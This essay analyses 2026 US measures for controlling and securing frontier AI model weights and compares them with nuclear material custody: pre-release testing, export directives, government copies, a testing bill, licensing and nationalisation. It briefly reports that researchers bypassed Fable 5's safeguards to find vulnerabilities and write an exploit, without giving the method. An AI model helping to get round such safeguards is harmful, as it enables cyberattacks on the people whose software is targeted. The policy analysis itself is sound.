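President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. The order has the director of the NSA decide which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking abilities. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with officials. The scheme is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

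The designation is a little like the Department of Energy's categories for plutonium and uranium, in that officials set a threshold and treat everything above it differently. But Category I plutonium is protected by stronger walls and more guards, while a designated model is only examined, which does not by itself make it harder to steal.

The order does not specify whether "access" means sending questions to the company's servers or receiving a copy of the weights, though it calls for protection against hackers and insiders on the government's side. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that sensitive details about models could become a target once they are concentrated in federal systems. It also notes that the review will have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

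The main drawback for the companies is delay. Open-weight models are only about three months behind, so a full 30-day review could use up a third of a company's lead.

The next measure, an export-control directive, was compulsory. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of organisations for defensive work. On 12 June the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to both models by all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

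The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The government restored access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June.

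The 1954 Act gave the Atomic Energy Commission a similar power over licences, but the Commission could use it only after Congress declared war or an emergency, and it had to pay for any damage. The government needed only a letter to issue its directive to Anthropic. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

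Only the ban on foreign employees had much to do with theft, because it reduced the number of insiders. It was a crude version of the rule that nobody may see Restricted Data without official approval, since it screened people by nationality without investigating them. Of six known spies in the Manhattan Project, such a ban would have stopped Fuchs and May, who were British, but not Hall, Greenglass, Seborer or Koval, who were American.

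The cutoff disrupted customers' work. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes automated work that froze partway through a task, and companies that rushed to switch to rivals, including cheaper Chinese models. Pushing American firms towards Chinese models is a clear drawback for a security measure.

The government could enforce its order because, as far as anyone knows, Anthropic and its cloud partners held every copy of the weights. In *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released*, the lawyer Forrest (2026) notes that action after a release may fail if the model is open or its weights have become known. A government can order a company to stop serving a model, but a thief abroad will ignore the order. Controlling how a model is used therefore depends on keeping its weights secure.

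The government then also began to influence who could use new models. In late June, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to organisations the government had vetted. OpenAI said this should not "become the long-term default" (quoted in RANE, 2026). David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, also objected, warning that the United States would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril" (quoted in Axios, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026).

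CNBC reported in July 2026 that the Trump administration was deciding which companies and organisations could have the latest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made these choices themselves, through programmes for cyber defenders called Glasswing and Daybreak. According to Quartz (2026), a new government programme, Gold Eagle, would have to approve partners before a model's launch. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases by private companies.

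It is hard to tell who is right because the rules are secret. The administration completed its testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), or by 13 October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, treats the result as a licensing system in practice and asks which models it covers and whether companies may still share them with foreign governments.

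Choosing who may use a model resembles the Commission's early practice of distributing nuclear material to approved laboratories. Unlike those laboratories, which received the material itself, most customers never receive the weights. Excluding some customers may therefore prevent misuse or distillation, but it does not make the weights harder to steal. The choice affects the risk of theft more when a partner gets its own copy, as the Mistral leak showed.

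It also weakens other countries' defences. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the administration was keeping allies from the most powerful models. An ally without access cannot use these models to find flaws in its own software, including software that Americans also use.

### A company's model in a government laboratory

The US government already holds a copy of at least one privately developed model. In January 2025 OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) that it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Scientists from the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia weapons laboratories would also use it.

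In May 2025, OpenAI staff arrived at Los Alamos with armed guards, carrying the weights of the company's o3 model in locked metal briefcases, according to Joshua Keating's Vox article *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. By 28 August, the lab's Venado supercomputer was running o3 on a classified network for work that includes studying how plutonium ages (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

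The briefcases and guards made this look like a delivery of nuclear material, but OpenAI still had its own copies afterwards.

OpenAI presumably kept title to the model, while the laboratory has custody of its copy through Triad, the contractor that runs the site. It is less clear who controls the model's use. OpenAI announced that it would review nuclear security uses carefully and selectively, and that its researchers with clearances would advise on safety. OpenAI can review the uses that the laboratory reports, but it would have trouble discovering unreported ones because it cannot see the network the model runs on.

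The arrangement uses the nuclear system's model of a guarded, contractor-run laboratory. The copy at Los Alamos cannot be reached over the internet because the laboratory's computers are not connected to outside networks. Scientists can query the model from their desks without needing access to the weights. But the people who maintain Venado may be able to reach the weights, and OpenAI's own copies are no safer than before. Like any second copy, the one at Los Alamos raises the total risk of theft unless the government also helps protect OpenAI's copies.

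In this case the extra risk was probably small, because o3 was no longer OpenAI's best model. The company had released GPT-5 three weeks before the laboratory's August announcement. A classified nuclear network would also likely hold information more valuable to a thief than o3's weights.

Because the secure network is isolated, somebody has to bring each new model to the site, and the laboratory's version soon falls behind. Vox reports that moving Venado to that network cut off several unclassified research projects, which is one reason the laboratory planned two more supercomputers. Such machines can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

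Government copies may soon become more common. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets AI policy for the military and intelligence agencies. It requires agencies to make sure that no company has "the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that American forces depend on. Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, explains that the underlying problem is that these agencies run on AI infrastructure they do not own.

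The agencies may meet this requirement "through contractual clauses or other means". Under a contract, the government can penalize a company for switching off a model, but the company can still do it as long as the model runs on the company's servers. The surest way to prevent this is to run a separate copy on government machines. The requirement also conflicts with splitting the key to the weights between company and state, because a company that held a necessary share could prevent the military from using the model.

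Trump also told the agencies to obtain models from several companies and to set up exchanges that make models available across multiple secure networks. Each isolated network probably needs its own copy. Suppose, as before, that a well-guarded government copy has a 3 percent yearly chance of theft. With copies on three networks and independent risks, the chance of losing at least one is

$$P = 1-0.97^3 \approx 8.7\%$$

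That is close to the 10 percent assumed for a company with its present security. A government can guard each copy well and still lose much of the benefit if it makes too many copies.

### Weights on request

Congress could also make companies hand over their weights. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for AI systems trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations. On request, developers would have to provide the materials needed for the programme, which could include their code, training data and model weights.

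A developer that refused could not deploy the system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. For a company the size of Anthropic, which Fortune (2026) valued at roughly $1 trillion in July, the ban on deployment would hurt much more than the fine.

The bill also requires the programme to propose options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization", if artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise. The department would have 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on licensing. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the bill in September 2025 and will have to reintroduce it if Congress does not pass it before its current term ends in early January 2027.

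The bill would leave title to the weights with the companies, so it would not nationalise them, though people sometimes describe it as a step towards nationalisation. Its immediate effect on security would come from the copies the department held. If the department asked several companies for weights, it would have a collection of the best American models, which would be a highly attractive target. The bill has no rules on how the department must guard the copies, how many it may make or when it must delete them. Executive Order 14409 does require protections against hackers and insiders, although its scheme is voluntary.

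To find out what a stolen model could do, testers need access to its weights. A thief would retrain the model to remove its safeguards, so testers have to retrain it too. Testers who can only ask the model questions learn how well those safeguards work.

Government testers could examine a model without taking a copy away. Nuclear inspectors visit the plant where the material is, and AI testers could similarly work on the company's machines, using their own software and with company staff unable to interfere. This would require more travel and coordination, and the company might learn something about classified tests. For the most sensitive tests, the government could bring one copy to a secure site and delete it afterwards. An amendment making on-site inspection the normal method would keep most of the bill's value and remove much of its risk.

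### "Soft" nationalisation

Some writers call the gradual build-up of government powers over AI companies *soft nationalisation*. On this view, the government adds pre-release tests, export controls, security rules and limits on customers until it controls whatever matters for national security, without ever taking over a company. The measures of 2026 fit this description fairly well. Insurance Journal (2026) notes that the June order disclaimed a licensing regime, but that the administration then moved to create one.

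"Soft nationalisation" is too broad a term to help with decisions about custody. It covers both requiring security clearances for people who can copy the weights and banning foreign customers, but only the clearances would do much to reduce the risk from insiders.

Adam Thierer, writing for the R Street Institute, uses the same term for government shareholdings and profit-sharing deals. He reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the big AI companies, and that Trump administration officials have held early talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about shares or profits.

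Even a government that held half the shares in an AI company would have neither full title to the weights nor custody of them, because the weights belong to the company, not its shareholders. The government might use its votes to demand better security, but it can already do that by law. If it had to pay the market price, half of Anthropic alone would cost about $500 billion at a valuation of $1 trillion.

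Government shareholding copies the nuclear system's public ownership without the controls that protected the material, and it might even weaken security. A government that received half of a company's profits would lose money whenever its own inspectors ordered an expensive repair. The Atomic Energy Commission had a comparable conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, which was a major reason Congress broke it up in 1974.

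### A licence to hold dangerous weights

A better model is the naval fuel plant at Erwin, where a private firm guards uranium under a federal licence. An AI developer could likewise keep its weights as long as it met security rules and let inspectors check that it did.

The government has started to offer the assistance part of this arrangement. In NSPM-11, Trump told the Defense and Energy departments, the NSA and the director of national intelligence to form partnerships with willing companies by early October. The partnerships may include threat intelligence, help with vetting staff, joint mock attacks, better protection for data centres and security research that companies could not do alone. A company would need most of this help to resist a foreign intelligence service while keeping control of its weights.

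The partnerships are voluntary, however, so a careless or hurried company can decline the help, and its model may be just as dangerous. A licence would make the duties compulsory for everyone whose model was above the threshold.

An AI licence would also have to apply earlier than the measures of 2026, which mainly concern release. A model is worth stealing as soon as training has made it useful, and the company may then test it for months before releasing it. Nuclear licences apply once a firm possesses the material. An AI licence could apply from the start of any training run above a set size, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill already treats a company as a covered developer once it takes steps to begin one.

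Many of the licence conditions could come from nuclear practice, including a written description of the attacker, tests by government hackers, official vetting and two-person approval of exports. The licence could also require a register of copies and a hardware limit on outgoing data. These rules target insiders, stolen accounts, forgotten copies and slow theft over the network.

A licence also creates new risks. A regulator that kept a detailed security plan for every company would hold information that could help someone break into any of them. Inspectors could reduce this danger by reading the plans on site and taking away only their findings. The inspectors are also new insiders, so they should be able to see how a company guards its weights without being able to copy the weights.

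Enforcement may be the hardest part. Revoking a popular model's licence would cut off its customers, as happened in June 2026, and officials might hesitate to do that over a fault like a broken alarm. Smaller penalties, such as daily fines or a ban on training new models until the company fixed the fault, would be easier to use.

After revocation, a company could delete its weight files, whereas plutonium has to go to another guarded site. The regulator could watch the company delete every copy on the register, but could not be certain that no other copy existed.

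Anthropic has called for Congress to pass laws on the testing and release of frontier models that apply equally to all developers. Rules on custody would be more intrusive. The burdens would fall mainly on the companies, including slower engineering and perhaps the loss of some foreign staff from the most sensitive jobs. These could be too much for a small developer, so the rules would need to apply only above a high threshold.

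### A government site for the most dangerous models

A stricter arrangement would leave most models with their developers and put only the most dangerous ones in a government facility run by a contractor. The state might own these models or only guard them. The obvious precedent is Los Alamos, which received a copy of OpenAI's o3. But OpenAI kept its own copies, and this arrangement would protect a model only if the developer gave up all of its copies.

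The facility would take the weights off the company's network and give the federal government control over how they could leave. Commercial deadlines would no longer affect security decisions. But the plan also adds a risky transfer, a new group of insiders and a site where one successful attack could expose several models. Using contractors doesn't guarantee protection against insiders, as a senior manager at the contractor Trenchant sold hacking tools to a Russian broker.

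The government would need a way to decide which models belong in its custody. The NSA's classified tests could do this, but they cover only hacking ability, and a model might be dangerous because of what it knows about biology. Nobody can be sure what a model can do until much of its training is over, and by then the company's computers already hold many copies of it.

Training the model at the government site would avoid the transfer but require an enormous computer. Venado can do about $10^{19}$ calculations a second at its theoretical peak, according to Vox. For a training run at the Hawley-Blumenthal threshold, that gives

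$$\frac{10^{26}}{10^{19}\ \text{per second}} = 10^7\ \text{seconds} \approx 116\ \text{days}$$

Training runs often reach only about a third of a machine's peak speed, so the run would actually take closer to a year. The largest runs have probably far exceeded this threshold already. A government laboratory would need a machine many times larger than Venado to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

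Running and testing a finished model takes far fewer chips, so a site that only receives models is more realistic. It would still have to be ready in advance. Seven months passed between OpenAI's announcement in January 2025 and the laboratory's report that o3 was running on a classified network. Anthropic revealed Mythos Preview in April 2026, and about five months later anyone could download a model with similar hacking abilities. A site that needed seven months to get Mythos Preview running would have finished about two months after that.

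The state would therefore have to pay for security-cleared staff and idle machines while it waited for a model that might require them. Trump has asked officials to plan secure computing facilities for national security work, but building them depends on funding from Congress.

Federal guards and security staff could instead take over a separate area of the company's data centre where the dangerous model already runs. If they controlled every exit, the state would have custody without moving the weights. This could happen within weeks if the company had prepared the area, and would avoid the cost of a second data centre. It would be less secure than a site designed for the purpose, because outside suppliers and company engineers would have worked there before the guards arrived. That may be an acceptable compromise for a model that needs exceptional protection for only a few months.

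### Taking over the companies

Spencer Ackerman (2026) wants the state to take title, custody and control of use together. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, he calls advanced AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs and argues that the public should take over their companies without paying for them. He cites the threat to office jobs and researchers' fears of human extinction. He sees the issue as one of sovereignty and proposes using the Defense Production Act of 1950 to carry out the takeover.

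The Defense Production Act would probably not be enough for the government to take ownership of frontier AI weights. It lets the President make companies give priority to government orders, but the part that allowed the government to requisition property lapsed in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress. Congress could pass a new law, as it did for fissionable material in 1946, but the Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property.

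Buying Anthropic alone at $1 trillion would cost as much as 2,000 security facilities at $500 million each. A government that only wanted to prevent theft could get far more protection for its money by paying for security directly.

Nationalisation would end the conflict between profit and security, and it would let the state decide how many copies should exist. But the change of ownership could be dangerous. Engineers would learn that they were about to lose their shares, and some would object to working for the government. Many of them might still have access to the weights, and an insider with a grievance could copy a model before the new owner had worked out who had access. Taking over without warning would reduce this risk, but a nationalisation law would have to pass Congress, so employees would know about it well in advance. Payment might also help, because employees who received a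 fair price for their shares would have less reason for revenge.

Ackerman also objects that AI companies are embedding themselves in the security state. Nationalisation would stop the companies from profiting from this, but it could also give security agencies the weights and remove the companies' power to refuse the agencies' demands. His plan would need strong outside control over those agencies to achieve his aims.

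Thierer rejects both full nationalisation and government shareholding. He describes markets as a process of discovery in which competing firms try different ideas and customers find out which ones work. He expects innovation to suffer if the state owns the industry, because officials would then have to choose the firms and technical designs.

Thierer's objection is mainly about progress, but it also affects security. If state ownership slowed American developers while Chinese ones did not slow, the American lead would shrink, and there would be less to gain from protecting the weights. The objection is weaker against a licence or a government site for a few models, because companies could still compete over what to build, but it applies to a licence so expensive that only one or two companies could afford it.
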